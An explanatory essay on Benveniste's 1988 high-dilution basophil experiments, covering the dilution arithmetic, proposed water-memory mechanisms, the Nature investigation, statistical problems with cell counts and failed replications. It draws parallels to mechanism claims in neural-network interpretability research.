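# Effects reported without a mechanism: Benveniste's high-dilution experiments and surprising claims in AI interpretability

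## The 1988 claim and what it means to lack a mechanism

On 30 June 1988, *Nature* published a paper by thirteen scientists in France, Israel, Italy and Canada, working under the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste. The paper, *Human basophil degranulation triggered by very dilute antiserum against IgE* (Davenas et al., 1988), reported that an antibody solution still acted on human blood cells at high dilution, meaning that it had been diluted so far that it should have contained no antibody. This led to the hypothesis, called water memory, that water keeps the biological activity of a substance no longer in it. Neither Benveniste nor anyone else could say how that would work.

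Similarly, researchers who study artificial neural networks often report a striking effect, or propose a mechanism for one (the parts and steps by which a cause produces its effect), before anyone has shown what causes what. The comparison is limited because water memory contradicts well-tested chemistry, whereas a neural network certainly has a mechanism, and researchers can inspect the network and change it.

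### What the experiment measured

Immunoglobulin E, or IgE, is the class of antibody that causes hay fever and some kinds of asthma. IgE molecules sit on the surface of basophils, a type of white blood cell filled with granules of histamine and other chemicals. When an allergen such as pollen binds to two or more IgE molecules at once and links them, the cell releases these chemicals in a process called basophil degranulation. The histamine causes sneezing and watery eyes. Researchers can trigger degranulation without an allergen by adding anti-IgE, an antibody from another animal species that binds to human IgE and links the molecules in the same way.

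Measuring the histamine directly is technically difficult, as the clinical immunologist Richard Kay (1988) explains in *Is there antibody there?* A simpler method is to stain the basophils. Those that still hold their granules turn red and emptied ones stay colourless, so a technician can count the red cells under a microscope and interpret a fall in their number as degranulation.

The starting question was an ordinary one: how little anti-IgE is enough? According to Kay, the activity at first weakened with dilution, as anyone would expect, until the solution did no more than the plain diluent. Benveniste's team went on diluting, and the activity came back. It faded and returned again and again. Over dilutions from 10² (one part in a hundred) to 10¹²⁰, Davenas and colleagues described successive peaks at which 40 to 60% of the basophils degranulated. The effect appeared only if the experimenters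 shook the solution vigorously as they diluted it; Kay gives the minimum as twelve seconds of violent mixing. (Other accounts differ on the highest dilution. Kay has 10¹⁴⁰, and some later ones have 10⁶⁰. The paper's abstract has 10¹²⁰.)

The peaks moved from one series of dilutions to the next. In *When Not to Believe the Unbelievable*, the physician Wallace Sampson (1989) pointed to the paper's concession that the waves could shift by one or two dilutions with every fresh series and that they depended on the blood sample. From the paper's graph he calculated that a peak was on average 3.94 dilutions from the neighbouring troughs. If a peak moves two dilutions one way and a trough moves two the other, they meet. Sampson concluded that the peaks were random. That goes somewhat too far, since an uncontrolled variable, such as the donor's blood, could move a real peak. But the shifting makes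 the claim much less specific, because nobody could use the paper to predict whether the dilution at 10³⁷ would be active on a given day. The paper could still support a looser prediction, that some high dilutions would be active and that shaken water with no antibody in its history would not.

### Benveniste and the homeopathy firms

Benveniste was an established scientist. He ran Unit 200 of INSERM, the French national institute for medical research, in the Paris suburb of Clamart, and he had made his name in the 1970s by discovering platelet-activating factor, a substance involved in inflammation.

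His result mattered far beyond immunology because of homeopathy, a system of medicine that the German physician Samuel Hahnemann introduced in the early nineteenth century. Homeopaths dilute a substance step by step, shaking it hard each time, often well past the point where any of it should remain, and believe this makes the remedy stronger. A shaken high dilution that triggered a reaction in a standard allergy test would have given them the laboratory evidence they lacked.

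Accounts of how the work began conflict. *Remembering the memory* (2013), by Philip Ball, a science writer who joined *Nature* just after the paper came out, says that in 1987 the team noticed by chance degranulation at concentrations that should have been too low to cause it. *The continuing mystery of the Memory of Water* (online 2017), by Bernard Poitevin, one of the paper's co-authors, gives a longer history. Poitevin was studying homeopathy alongside immunology, and in 1981 he showed Benveniste some preliminary results with homeopathic medicines. In 1983 INSERM signed contracts with two manufacturers. Boiron wanted a study of how high dilutions of histamine and platelet-activating factor affected basophils and mast cells (a related cell type). Laboratoires Homéopathiques de France wanted to know how various homeopathic medicines affected inflammation and allergy. The 1988 paper is dedicated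 to that firm's research director.

Poitevin's version is probably the better one, because he was in the laboratory and contracts and conference papers support it. He also recalls that the team submitted a second high-dilution paper, on histamine, to *Nature* in 1987, which the journal did not accept. The funding from interested firms suggests that the laboratory had spent about five years looking for effects of this kind before it published this one, rather than stumbling on an anomaly, though such funding doesn't make a measurement wrong.

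### How much antibody was left

The arithmetic needs only a starting concentration and the weight of the molecule. Assume 1 milligram of antibody per millilitre and a molar mass of 150,000 grams, a typical figure for an antibody. One millilitre then contains

0.001 g ÷ 150,000 g/mol ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ mol,

and multiplying by Avogadro's number, 6.02 × 10²³ molecules per mole, gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ molecules. Every tenfold dilution divides this by ten, so after *n* steps the expected number per millilitre is 4 × 10¹⁵⁻ⁿ.

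After 15 steps, a millilitre would contain an average of four antibody molecules. After 16 the average is 0.4, so roughly one millilitre in three would contain any antibody. After 20 steps it would be one in 25,000. At a dilution of 10¹²⁰, the expected number is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ per millilitre, and a fair chance of finding a single molecule would require more than 10¹⁷ times the volume of the observable universe. The assumed starting concentration hardly matters. If the solution were a hundred times as strong, the expected number would fall below one two steps later, leaving about a hundred of the 120 steps still to come.

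All this assumes that dilution works perfectly. The abstract refers only to a "calculated absence" of antibody, and real molecules stick to glass and gather at surfaces. Martin Chaplin, a chemist with some sympathy for memory effects, discusses one such case on Water Structure and Science's *Memory of Water* page. Gold nanoparticles collected at the surface of the liquid and passed from tube to tube, so their concentration never dropped below a few nanograms per millilitre, however many times the experimenters diluted the liquid. *Pathological Water Science* (2020), a review of four other disputed findings about water, attributes most of their odd results to dissolved substances that are very hard to remove.

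Leftover antibody would be an ordinary cause, but it fits the reported pattern badly, because a constant residue should give steady activity or none, and the paper described activity that rose and fell in waves. Impurities are a separate concern, because at these dilutions even the cleanest laboratory water contains far more of almost any contaminant than of anti-IgE.

### Why the structure of water cannot do the job

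The authors suggested that information must have passed into the water during the dilution and shaking, and that water could act as a template for the antibody, for example through "an infinite hydrogen-bonded network or electric and magnetic fields". Ball (2007), in *A bad memory*, could find no objective meaning in this. We can still ask what such a template would have to do.

Any such structure in the water would first have to last. A hydrogen bond is the weak attraction between a hydrogen atom in one water molecule and the oxygen atom of another. In the liquid, these bonds break and re-form after about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. *Ultrafast memory loss and energy redistribution in the hydrogen bond network* (Cowan, Bruner and colleagues, 2005) used infrared spectroscopy of the oxygen-hydrogen bond in an extremely thin film of ordinary water, and found that the liquid essentially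 loses the memory of its structure within 50 femtoseconds, a twentieth of a picosecond. Confining the water barely helps. *Against all odds*, a review of homeopathy's persistent popularity, cites a rearrangement time of about 1.3 picoseconds for trapped water. The physicist José Teixeira told LiveScience that no structure ever observed in liquid water lasts longer than on the order of a picosecond. These numbers measure somewhat different things, but the differences don't matter here because the shaking lasts twelve seconds, or twelve trillion picoseconds.

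Even if a pattern lasted, dilution would thin it out exactly as it does the antibody, unless the pattern copied itself into the fresh water at every step. Each tenfold dilution leaves behind nine tenths of the old water and adds water that has never been near the antibody. The pattern would also have to be selective. The water has touched minerals, glass, dissolved gases and countless other things, and nothing in the proposal explains why it would keep an impression of anti-IgE and lose the rest. Chaplin, though sympathetic, makes this objection himself. Finally, the pattern would have to act on a basophil as the antibody does. Ball points out that an impression of a molecule is a negative of it, and there is no reason for a negative to behave like the original. An antibody's activity also depends on particular chemical groups at particular places in a folded protein, and water has no such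 groups.

The best reply to the argument from short-lived bonds is an analogy on the website Water Structure and Science. A wave can cross an ocean while the water in it keeps changing, so a cluster of molecules might outlive its individual bonds. The logic is fair, since fast turnover of the parts does not prove that the whole is short-lived. But the analogy does not explain selection or copying, and the same page cites a nuclear magnetic resonance search that found no clusters lasting longer than a millisecond in homeopathic preparations, at least above a concentration of 5 micromoles per litre.

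Most of the detailed proposals appeared in a 2007 special issue of the journal *Homeopathy* on the subject. David Anick and John Ives proposed that silica holds the memory. Glass releases small amounts of silicate into water, and they suggested that this silicate forms tiny particles around the original substance and takes on its shape. Ball objects that chemists have seen such templating only at high silicate concentrations and with positively charged templates, that the resulting cast is crude, and that silicate particles tend to fall apart in very dilute solutions. The particles would also have to reproduce after the template had gone, at just the rate that offsets each dilution. Anick and Ives suggested that the momentary pressure of shaking lets the particles imprint a cage-like structure on the water, which then moulds new particles, but they had no experiment to support this.

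Also in 1988, the Italian physicists Giuliano Preparata and Emilio Del Giudice proposed a grander idea, that quantum effects organise water into large "coherent domains" that could hold information. In a column for *Chemistry World*, Ball replies that nobody has observed these domains in water or explained how they would produce a memory if they existed.

Some of the other candidate mechanisms involve accepted chemistry. Shaking water produces very small gas bubbles and traces of hydrogen peroxide, which can persist for weeks and influence immune cells. But a control tube of plain water, shaken equally hard, would contain the same peroxide and bubbles, so neither can carry information specific to anti-IgE. Water Structure and Science accordingly lists both among the causes of non-specific effects. Another suggestion starts from a report that some molecules gather into larger clusters as a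 solution gets weaker. One large cluster might then survive many dilutions, but only in a handful of tubes, so most high dilutions would have no effect.

In the sceptical paper in the same issue, *Can water possibly have a memory?*, Teixeira (2007) argues that water memory is incompatible with what physicists know about pure water, and that anyone who still wants a physical explanation should look at other molecules and dissolved gases. Francis Beauvais, another co-author of the 1988 paper, concedes in *Benveniste's Experiments Explained by a Non-Conventional Experimenter Effect* (2018) that no convincing physical evidence for the memory has appeared. He instead proposes a highly unorthodox probabilistic model in which water has no role.

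### Unknown, untested and excluded

"There is no known mechanism" can describe quite different states of knowledge.

A mechanism is *unknown* when nobody has established the cause but well-tested theory does not rule one out. Gas hydrates, ice-like solids in which cages of water molecules trap a gas, are an example. The liquid from a melted hydrate will form hydrate again faster than a fresh solution would, for up to several hours after melting. Water Structure and Science suggests that leftover dissolved gas or tiny bubbles are the cause, and reports published work on both sides of the question of whether the effect is real. Explaining the effect would not require chemists to give up any established theory.

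A mechanism is *untested* when somebody has proposed a definite cause but nobody has done the experiment that would check it. The silica hypothesis was untested in 2007. Anick and Ives included a section on experiments to test it, but according to Ball, the section describes possible experiments and gives no results. An obvious test would be to repeat the dilutions in plastic tubes, which shed no silicate. The hypothesis is implausible as well as untested.

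A mechanism is *excluded* when well-tested theory rules out any cause of the kind the effect would need. For example, theory rules out a lasting, selective, self-copying pattern in the hydrogen bonds of liquid water. This doesn't settle whether Benveniste's technicians counted fewer red cells. They may well have, because of contamination or an artefact, which is a result produced by the method of measurement or analysis rather than by the thing studied.

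The category a claim belongs to therefore depends on its wording. In June 1988, "Something lowered the count of stained cells" described an effect with an unknown cause. "Silicate particles lowered it" proposed a cause that was untested. "The water remembered the antibody", the version that reached the newspapers, proposed a cause that was already excluded when the claim appeared.

### The parts of a neural network

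A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a language model, the input is text cut into short pieces called tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds the results, and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the predictions (or, in later stages, whole answers) get better by some measure.

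Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. A programmer can print every weight and still not know why the model answered as it did. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings.

Most of that research deals with activations, the numbers that a part of the network computes for a given input. Activations vary with the text, while the weights stay fixed after training. At each token and each layer, a large language model computes a list of thousands of activations, which researchers can treat as a point, or vector, in a space with thousands of dimensions.

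An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. For the current token, it scores each token up to that point, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings over a mixture of information from those positions according to the weights. In "Marie put the violin away because she was tired", a head working at "she" might give most of its weight to "Marie". Large models have hundreds or thousands of heads, and several may do much the same thing.

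A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a network's activations. The researchers collect the activation vector *h* for many labelled sentences and look for a vector *w* and a number *b* such that *w·h + b* is positive for the past tense and negative otherwise. If this works on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense that a simple formula can extract, although the network may not use that information.

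A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum,

*h* ≈ *b* + *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + …,

where the *d*'s are directions from a long learned list, sometimes with millions of entries, and the *f*'s measure how strongly each one is present. Its training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once, so that nearly all the *f*'s are zero for any particular input. The entries are called features. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "legal language" or "insults". The name is their reading of the examples; the SAE itself supplies only a direction and a number.

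In an ablation, researchers remove or neutralise a component, for instance by setting a head's output to zero or to its average over many texts, and run the network again. If the model chose the right pronoun 95% of the time before the ablation and 60% after, its performance depended on that head in some way.

A claim about a mechanism in a network combines several assertions. For example, "Head 7 in layer 12 copies the gender of the subject to the position before the pronoun, and later layers use it to choose between *he* and *she*" includes assertions about where the activations are, what they represent, and whether later layers rely on them. A probe can support the assertion about representation, but neither an accurate probe nor a well-named SAE feature establishes that later layers rely on the activations, because that is a causal claim.

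The three kinds of missing mechanism also apply to neural networks, although the arithmetic is fully known, since a computer has carried out every step and can repeat it. Researchers lack a description short enough to understand and good enough to predict what happens when they change something. If a model has an ability and nobody has found the parts responsible, the mechanism in this sense is unknown. If researchers find a pattern with a probe and say that the model uses it, but haven't intervened to check, the mechanism is untested, and testing it often takes only days.

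Exclusion is rarer but does occur. In most language models, an attention head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. Suppose a researcher reports that the activations at the third word of random word lists reveal the tenth word. The network has no route by which that information could reach the third word, so it makes sense to look for a leak in the experiment, such as lists that appear in both the probe's training data and its test data. Anyone can confirm the exclusion by reading the model's code, whereas the case against water memory rests on decades of measurements of liquid water.

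## How the cells were counted and what the investigators found

Well-tested theory rules out water memory, but that doesn't explain why the Clamart laboratory counted fewer stained cells after adding high dilutions. To explain the counts, we have to look at how the experimenters counted and what they knew while counting.

### From the test tube to a percentage

After diluting and shaking the anti-IgE, the experimenter added samples of the dilutions to white blood cells from a donor, gave the basophils time to react, and stained them with toluidine blue. According to Rousseau (1992), in *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, the dye colours the granules, so a basophil emptied of them does not turn red. The experimenter then put a little of the suspension into a counting chamber under a microscope and counted the red cells.

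This method detects degranulation only indirectly, as missing red cells. Red cells can also be missing because the sample happened to contain fewer basophils, or because the stain took badly. The laboratory therefore needed a control, a sample of the same cells treated with something that should have no effect. Rousseau describes one that used an antibody against IgG, a class of immunoglobulin that was not in the preparation. If the experimenter counts *C* red cells in the control and *T* in the test sample, the degranulation is

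*D* = 100 × (*C* − *T*) / *C* per cent.

With 80 red cells in the control and 40 in the test sample, *D* is 50%, in the middle of the range that the 1988 paper gave for its peaks. Rousseau reads the paper's graph as showing about 80% degranulation at the first two dilutions and then an oscillation around 20%. A control count that is too high inflates every result calculated from it. If the true number is 80 and the experimenter counts 90, a test sample in which no cells have degranulated will show 11% degranulation.

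Real basophils can also be hard to classify as red or colourless. The biochemist Elie Shneour, who visited the laboratory in September 1988, wrote in *The Benveniste Case* (1989) that it is often difficult to tell an intact cell from a degranulated one with a standard stain, and that people can disagree about it. Suppose that two identical samples each contain 100 basophils, 60 of them plainly red and 40 doubtful. An experimenter who knows which sample is which could, without being dishonest, count 30 of the doubtful cells as red in the control and only 10 in the test sample. She would then record 90 and 70, which is 22% degranulation. Basophils are hard to count even when nobody has a theory at stake, and reviewers at the Belgian university hospital UZ Leuven describe the reliability of basophil counting as "rather poor".

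### Seven repetitions in July

*Nature* had accepted the paper on condition that Benveniste let a team chosen by the journal watch the experiment. About a week after publication, three men arrived in Clamart: John Maddox, the editor of *Nature* and a physicist by training; James Randi, a stage magician known for exposing psychics; and Walter Stewart, an organic chemist at the US National Institutes of Health who investigated scientific misconduct. According to Time's *The Water That Lost Its Memory*, they photographed the notebooks and videotaped the researchers.

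The team oversaw seven repetitions, relying mainly on Elisabeth Davenas, the paper's first author, for the procedure. The first four were not fully blinded. Science Frontiers, a newsletter about scientific anomalies, counts all four as positive, while another account describes three of them as somewhat favourable to Benveniste.

Benveniste then invited the visitors to design a stricter test. They put the samples in random order and replaced the labels with codes, so that nobody handling the tubes or counting the cells could know which dilution was which. This was external blinding, because outsiders held the key to the codes. *High Delusion* (Lattanzio, 1989) quotes the investigators as saying that they folded the key in aluminium foil, Randi sealed it in an envelope, and they taped the envelope to the laboratory ceiling. Before revealing the results, they asked whether anyone objected to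 the procedure, and nobody did. All three coded runs were negative.

According to the passage Ball quotes from the investigators' report, anti-IgE at ordinary dilutions still caused degranulation in the coded tests. So the donors' cells could react, the stain worked, and the person at the microscope could recognise a reaction without knowing where to expect one. But the ordinary reaction is larger than the one claimed for high dilutions, so this doesn't prove that the coded tests could have detected a weak effect.

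Seven runs is also a small sample. Suppose that blinding made no difference and that four of the seven runs were going to succeed anyway. The chance that all three coded runs would fail is then 1 in 35, or about 3%. If only three runs were going to succeed, the chance is 4 in 35, or about 11%. The coded runs also came last, so tiredness or a change of blood could have affected the results. But each run included many dilutions, so the seven runs provide more evidence than a count of successes and failures does.

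Lattanzio reports that the laboratory's notebooks also contained measurements that conflicted with the claim and that the paper left out. Kay likewise says that Benveniste chose to disregard the times when the experiment did not work. Researchers can have good reasons to discard a run, for instance if the cells don't respond even to ordinary anti-IgE, but they need to set the rule for doing so before they see the result and state that rule in the paper. If a paper omits the failures, readers cannot tell how often the effect appeared.

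Benveniste answered that a supposedly impossible effect should never occur, so it would deserve study even if it occurred only a quarter of the time. At that rate, the probability that all three coded runs would fail is 0.75³, or 42%, but the probability that all four uncoded runs would succeed is 0.25⁴, or 1 in 256. A success rate of one in four would therefore explain the coded failures but make the uncoded successes very surprising.

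### Repeat counts that agreed too well

The investigators also made a statistical argument about repeat counts. Two samples from the same well-mixed tube will contain different numbers of red cells, because chance determines which cells end up in each. These counts follow the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so a count with a true mean of *m* has a standard deviation of √*m*.

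For a mean of 80 cells, the standard deviation is √80, or about 9, so roughly two thirds of counts should fall between 71 and 89. The difference between two independent counts has a standard deviation of √(80 + 80), or about 13, because their variances add. Two counts should therefore agree to within three cells only about 22% of the time. Ten such pairs in a row would occur by chance about once in four million attempts.

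Careful work cannot reduce this scatter, because it comes from the sampling, and uneven pipetting or staining can only add to it. (The argument does require separate samples. Two counts of the very same cells ought to agree closely.) To combine pairs from tubes with different numbers of cells, a statistician can calculate

*z* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / √(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

for each pair of counts *x*₁ and *x*₂. If the counts are independent, *z* has a standard deviation of about 1 whatever the mean is. In the Clamart results without double blinding, repeat readings agreed more closely than chance allows. The investigators attributed this to unintentional bias: somebody who knows that the first count was 80 will tend to resolve the doubtful cells in a way that gives about 80 again.

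People who count blood cells had known about this problem for decades, though Science Frontiers dismissed it as "a statistical quibble". *Statistical control in haematology* refers to earlier sets of counts that were suspiciously close together. It also describes work from the 1930s by Joseph Berkson and colleagues, who wanted to relax the over-strict standards for a "good count" because they tempted technicians to adjust their numbers. A technician taught that close agreement shows skill may produce counts that agree too closely without meaning to deceive anyone.

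Randi overstated the argument in the *Skeptical Inquirer*, where he wrote that any data obtained by counting or measuring must follow a bell-shaped curve. Two readers wrote in to point out that this is false. One of them, Anton Sherwood, added that Stewart had apparently drawn a generic curve with a standard deviation of 1, but that curve is correct if Stewart first scaled the differences as in the formula above. The argument depends only on the narrower claim that independent counts of well-mixed cells vary at least as much as the Poisson distribution predicts.

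Kay found a similar oddity in the control experiments, where the published figures for cells treated with water alone ranged from 0 to 30% degranulation and were never negative. The laboratory counted cells by eye before and after treatment, so the second count should sometimes have been higher. If the true rate of spontaneous degranulation was 15% and the first count averaged 80, about one control in six should have been negative. Kay suspected some "massaging" of the data. A habit of recording negative results as zero would have the same effect.

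Neither oddity explains the peaks, and chance variation in the counts is not enough to explain them either. If nothing has happened in a tube and both counts average 80, the chance of a reading of 40% or more is roughly one in a thousand. But if biased reading, or a control count that was too high, had raised the whole curve to the 20% that Rousseau describes, about one tube in twenty would reach 40% by chance. These figures assume single counts, and averaging repeated counts would make such peaks rarer. Still, a modest bias plus ordinary scatter could produce some peaks of the reported size, in different places each time. The investigators wrote, in a line that Time quotes, that the hypothesis of water memory was "as unnecessary as it is fanciful".

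### Peaks in no fixed place

Sampson objected that the peaks could shift by up to half the distance to the next trough. Sampson also noticed that, according to the paper, the other laboratories had obtained similar results "at one or the other part of the high dilution scale", and that those from Toronto were preliminary. By that standard, two laboratories could confirm each other without having any active dilution in common.

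If the waves were real and shifted by only a limited amount between series, averaging many series would still have revealed them. Peak and trough were about four dilutions apart, so a full wave spanned about eight. If each new series shifted the wave by up to two whole dilutions in either direction, with every shift equally likely, the averaged wave would be slightly under half the original height. Random peaks would average out to a flat line. The laboratory could therefore have tested its claim of regular waves by averaging all its series, including the failures. The investigators saw some activity at high dilution in some runs, but Ball reports that it was neither repeatable nor periodic.

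### Benveniste's reply

*Nature* printed the investigators' report on 28 July 1988 under the title *"High-dilution" experiments a delusion*, together with an angry reply from Benveniste. He described a "tornado" of suspicion and pressure in which nobody could do scientific work. In the passages that Lattanzio quotes, he says that Stewart imposed silence in the counting room and once had to be asked not to scream, and that Randi performed tricks where Stewart was filling the counting chambers, distracting the technician who was supervising. Benveniste also complained that Davenas had to do far too much work.

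Some of this probably happened, since Time also reports that Randi did magic tricks during a crucial test. Tiredness and distraction could make a difficult count less accurate and hide a weak effect. But the laboratory still detected ordinary anti-IgE under the same conditions, and the problems continued after the visitors left. Poitevin, the paper's co-author, recalls in *The continuing mystery of the Memory of Water* that he, Benveniste and Davenas returned to the experiment the following week. They quickly realised, he writes, that Davenas could not reproduce the positive results and that there were technical problems. He adds that they had also had difficulties before publication.

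Benveniste also objected that the controls in the coded runs had been erratic. The formula for degranulation depends on the control, so erratic controls would make the three negative runs weaker evidence against him. They would also give readers a reason to distrust the positive runs, unless he could show that the controls had been steadier in uncoded runs.

Benveniste's complaint that none of the visitors was an immunologist matters less, because the laboratory's own experimenter counted the cells, and coding tubes or comparing repeat counts requires no knowledge of immunology. Benveniste did say that Stewart filled counting chambers himself, and poor filling could have made the counts more erratic.

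Benveniste also pointed to the agreement between laboratories, asking, "A fraud implying five labs?" Shneour saw a letter of 31 July 1988 from Boaz Robinzon of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who was still confident that the phenomenon was real and reproducible. But Benveniste had chosen the laboratories himself, and Davenas had worked in the Israeli one from 23 February to 2 March. Agreement of this kind is good evidence against a trick by one person in Clamart, but much weaker evidence against biased reading, which can affect any laboratory that uses the same stain and has the same expectations.

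The best evidence in Benveniste's favor may be a blinded experiment from before the investigators' visit. In April 1988 he had a legal official in Clamart seal the codes. Shneour obtained the official's four-page sworn statement, which the investigators did not have access to, and considered the procedure impeccable. The statement supports Benveniste's good faith, but Shneour describes only the precautions and gives no cell counts, so we cannot judge from his account how strong the result was.

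Benveniste argued in *Benveniste Replies*, a letter to *The Scientist*, that the controversy existed only because the data were unexplainable, and that nobody would have disputed them at a normal concentration. He was probably right that an ordinary result would not have brought a magician to his laboratory. But the missing failures and the overly close repeat counts would have been faults at any concentration.

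Lattanzio and Science Frontiers (1988) raised a fairer objection, that the investigators had never explained the data already in print. The investigators had shown that the claimed effect did not appear in three properly coded runs and that the laboratory's methods left room for bias, but they had not shown which of the published peaks came from biased reading. Some may have come from contamination or from differences between blood donors.

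### Whether "fraud" was fair

The published report did not accuse anyone of fraud. Its verdict was that the laboratory had "fostered and then cherished a delusion about the interpretation of its data". The choice of a magician and a misconduct investigator suggested something else, and Maddox told Time that "we began by thinking that someone was playing a trick on Benveniste". The investigators also disclosed, with dismay, that a contract with the homeopathic manufacturer Boiron paid the salaries of two of the paper's co-authors. (Boiron had paid the investigators' hotel bills as well.)

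Shneour writes that two of the three investigators later said fraud had been involved, and that he had heard both say so without qualification. In a 1992 lecture printed in Skeptic magazine, Randi said the investigators had shown "fudging of data" as well as serious problems with the protocol.

The statistics cannot distinguish invented counts from honest but biased ones. Invented repeat counts often agree too well, but so do counts by an honest person who remembers the first number. In either case, we would also expect a positive result to disappear when the samples are coded.

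Randi's other evidence was that somebody had apparently tampered with the envelope on the ceiling and moved a stepladder overnight. Benveniste and Jurgens, in *On the Role of Stage Magicians in Biological Research*, replied that nobody else had noticed this, and asked what the motive could have been, since the experiment that followed failed. Their point about motive is a good one, because if somebody did read the code, doing so didn't produce a positive result.

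Shneour thought the circumstances made fraud unlikely. Benveniste let visitors photocopy whatever they wanted and put up with humiliating precautions. The laboratory's five technicians belonged to a powerful union and had little to fear from him, so Shneour expected them to have exposed any trickery at once. He interviewed two of them and heard nothing suspicious. The argument about the technicians seems rather optimistic, since people stay silent for many reasons. Benveniste's openness is better evidence, because a man who knew his results were invented would have had little reason to invite *Nature* to design a blind test. His openness is weaker evidence about his staff, but Poitevin, who was there, also denies there was any fraud and calls Davenas a very conscientious experimenter. Ball, who spoke to Benveniste shortly before his death, thinks Benveniste fully believed what he said.

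Self-deception fits this evidence better than fraud does, and Rousseau reached the same view. People still accused Benveniste of fraud for years. A *New Scientist* article reproduced by NZ Skeptics says he later threatened to sue people for calling him a fraud, in a dispute that involved the French Nobel laureates Georges Charpak and François Jacob.

INSERM, Benveniste's employer, gave its judgement in July 1989, as the *Skeptical Inquirer* reported. Two committees thought very highly of the laboratory's work as a whole but were "extremely reserved" about the high dilutions. The institute criticised Benveniste for analysing his results too uncritically and for misusing his scientific authority with the public. The scientific committee wanted INSERM to stop funding the high-dilution research. Philippe Lazar, the director-general, did not endorse this because he thought it would interfere with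 a laboratory director's freedom. He asked Benveniste to look for sources of experimental error that could explain the results.

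## What happened when others repeated the experiment

Benveniste responded to the criticism by running new basophil experiments, supervised by the statistician Alfred Spira. The team coded the samples and tested high dilutions of anti-IgE and of *Apis mellifica*, a homeopathic remedy made from honeybees. *Nature* and *Science* rejected the paper, and the French Academy of Sciences published it in its proceedings in 1991. According to Wikipedia's *Jacques Benveniste*, which cites *Le Monde*, the Academy stopped the presses and destroyed the finished copies so it could relabel the article as a mere "right of reply".

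Guggisberg, Baumgartner and colleagues (2005), a Swiss team, count a 1991 study by Benveniste, Davenas and colleagues as a successful replication by Benveniste's group in their *Replication study concerning the effects of homeopathic dilutions of histamine*. Yet the 1991 paper's title sounds like a retraction. It is *L'agitation de solutions hautement diluées n'induit pas d'activité biologique spécifique*, or "Agitating highly diluted solutions does not induce specific biological activity". The title may have meant only that shaking has no effect by itself, without antibody in the solution's history. Either way, the claim had become weaker. According to Wikipedia, the results fell well short of the earlier pattern, and Beauvais (2008) writes in *Memory of water and blinding* that the large, regular waves could no longer be seen in this blind experiment.

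Poitevin, who co-wrote the published paper, recalls in *The continuing mystery of the Memory of Water* that in the two years after *Nature*'s visit, Davenas obtained some positive results with anti-IgE and the other experimenters did not. He says the manuscripts sent to *Nature* and *Science* had made this clear, but the version the Academy printed did not mention it.

### Two independent attempts

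Two groups with no connection to Benveniste's laboratory in Clamart tried to reproduce the anti-IgE effect. Both counted stained cells under a microscope, as his team had, and both worked blind. J. H. Ovelgönne and colleagues reported in the journal *Experientia* in 1992 that shaking very dilute anti-IgE had no effect on how basophils stained.

The better-known attempt appeared in *Nature* the next year. Hirst and colleagues (1993), in *Human basophil degranulation is not triggered by very dilute antiserum against human IgE*, followed the original methods as closely as they could over the same range of dilutions, from 10² to 10¹²⁰. They looked for a regular relation between dilution and degranulation, either a repeating wave or a smooth curve with a few bends (a polynomial), and found neither. They did report "a source of variation for which we cannot account", but said that no aspect of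 the data was consistent with the published claims.

A defender of the 1988 paper could object that the unexplained variation was the effect. If the active dilutions differ between blood donors, someone looking for one regular curve would miss them and see only scatter. Poitevin is similarly convinced that the response to high dilutions of anti-IgE depended on the donor and the state of the donor's immune system, and he concedes that the laboratory was not rigorous enough about this in 1988.

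Extra scatter supports the high-dilution claim only if it differs between the tubes diluted from antibody and the control tubes. Scatter that affects both equally could come from the staining, the temperature or the order of work. The scatter also limits how small an effect Hirst and colleagues could have detected. Their data are good evidence against regular waves with peaks of 40 to 60%, but weaker evidence against an irregular change of a few per cent.

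### The histamine studies

Most later basophil experiments tested whether highly diluted histamine inhibits degranulation. Basophils release histamine, which at ordinary concentrations binds to H2 receptors on their surface and reduces further degranulation. To test whether it still does this at high dilution, several laboratories treated the cells with diluted histamine, triggered them with an ordinary dose of anti-IgE, and measured how much weaker the reaction was than in cells treated with water. Because the substance is different and the effect is the opposite, a positive result would not confirm that highly diluted anti-IgE triggers degranulation, though it would need an equally impossible mechanism.

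Philippe Belon, Madeleine Ennis and colleagues first reported a European multi-centre trial in 1999. *Histamine dilutions modulate basophil activation* (Belon, Cumps, Ennis and colleagues, 2004) gave the full account, which combined three studies. In the first, four centres worked blind and counted basophils stained with alcian blue. They reported that histamine inhibited basophil activation at concentrations from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻³⁸ moles per litre. At 10⁻³⁰, one would expect a single histamine molecule in about 1.7 million litres. According to Guggisberg and colleagues, the results differed greatly between the four laboratories, which the trial's investigators attributed to differences between blood donors.

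The second study used flow cytometry in three laboratories. When a basophil degranulates, a protein called CD63 appears on its surface. The experimenter attaches a fluorescent label to this protein, and a machine passes the cells through a laser beam and counts those that light up, so nobody has to decide by eye whether a cell is red. In the third study, one laboratory measured the released histamine directly. Both studies supported the first, which was blinded but relied on people judging the cells by eye. Guggisberg and colleagues list neither the second nor the third study as reporting any blinding, so somebody may have known which sample was which.

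The team also tested whether the effect was specific. Histidine, a related molecule, had no effect. Cimetidine, a drug that blocks H2 receptors, reversed the inhibition in two laboratories, which the team took as evidence that the effect worked through the receptor. But ranitidine, which blocks the same receptor, did not reverse the inhibition in the one laboratory that tried it. The team wrote that they were "unable to explain our findings" and were publishing them to encourage others to investigate.

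Guggisberg and colleagues ran seven experiments at the University of Berne with blood from one donor, chosen for having plentiful basophils that reacted moderately to anti-IgE. They tested an ordinary histamine solution (10⁻² moles per litre) and seven high dilutions between 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻³⁴, picked because earlier studies had found the largest effects in that range. Each had its own control, made by diluting water with water and shaking it in the same way. They coded the solutions with letters, tested each in triplicate, and had a computer assign every sample a new position on the plate for each experiment.

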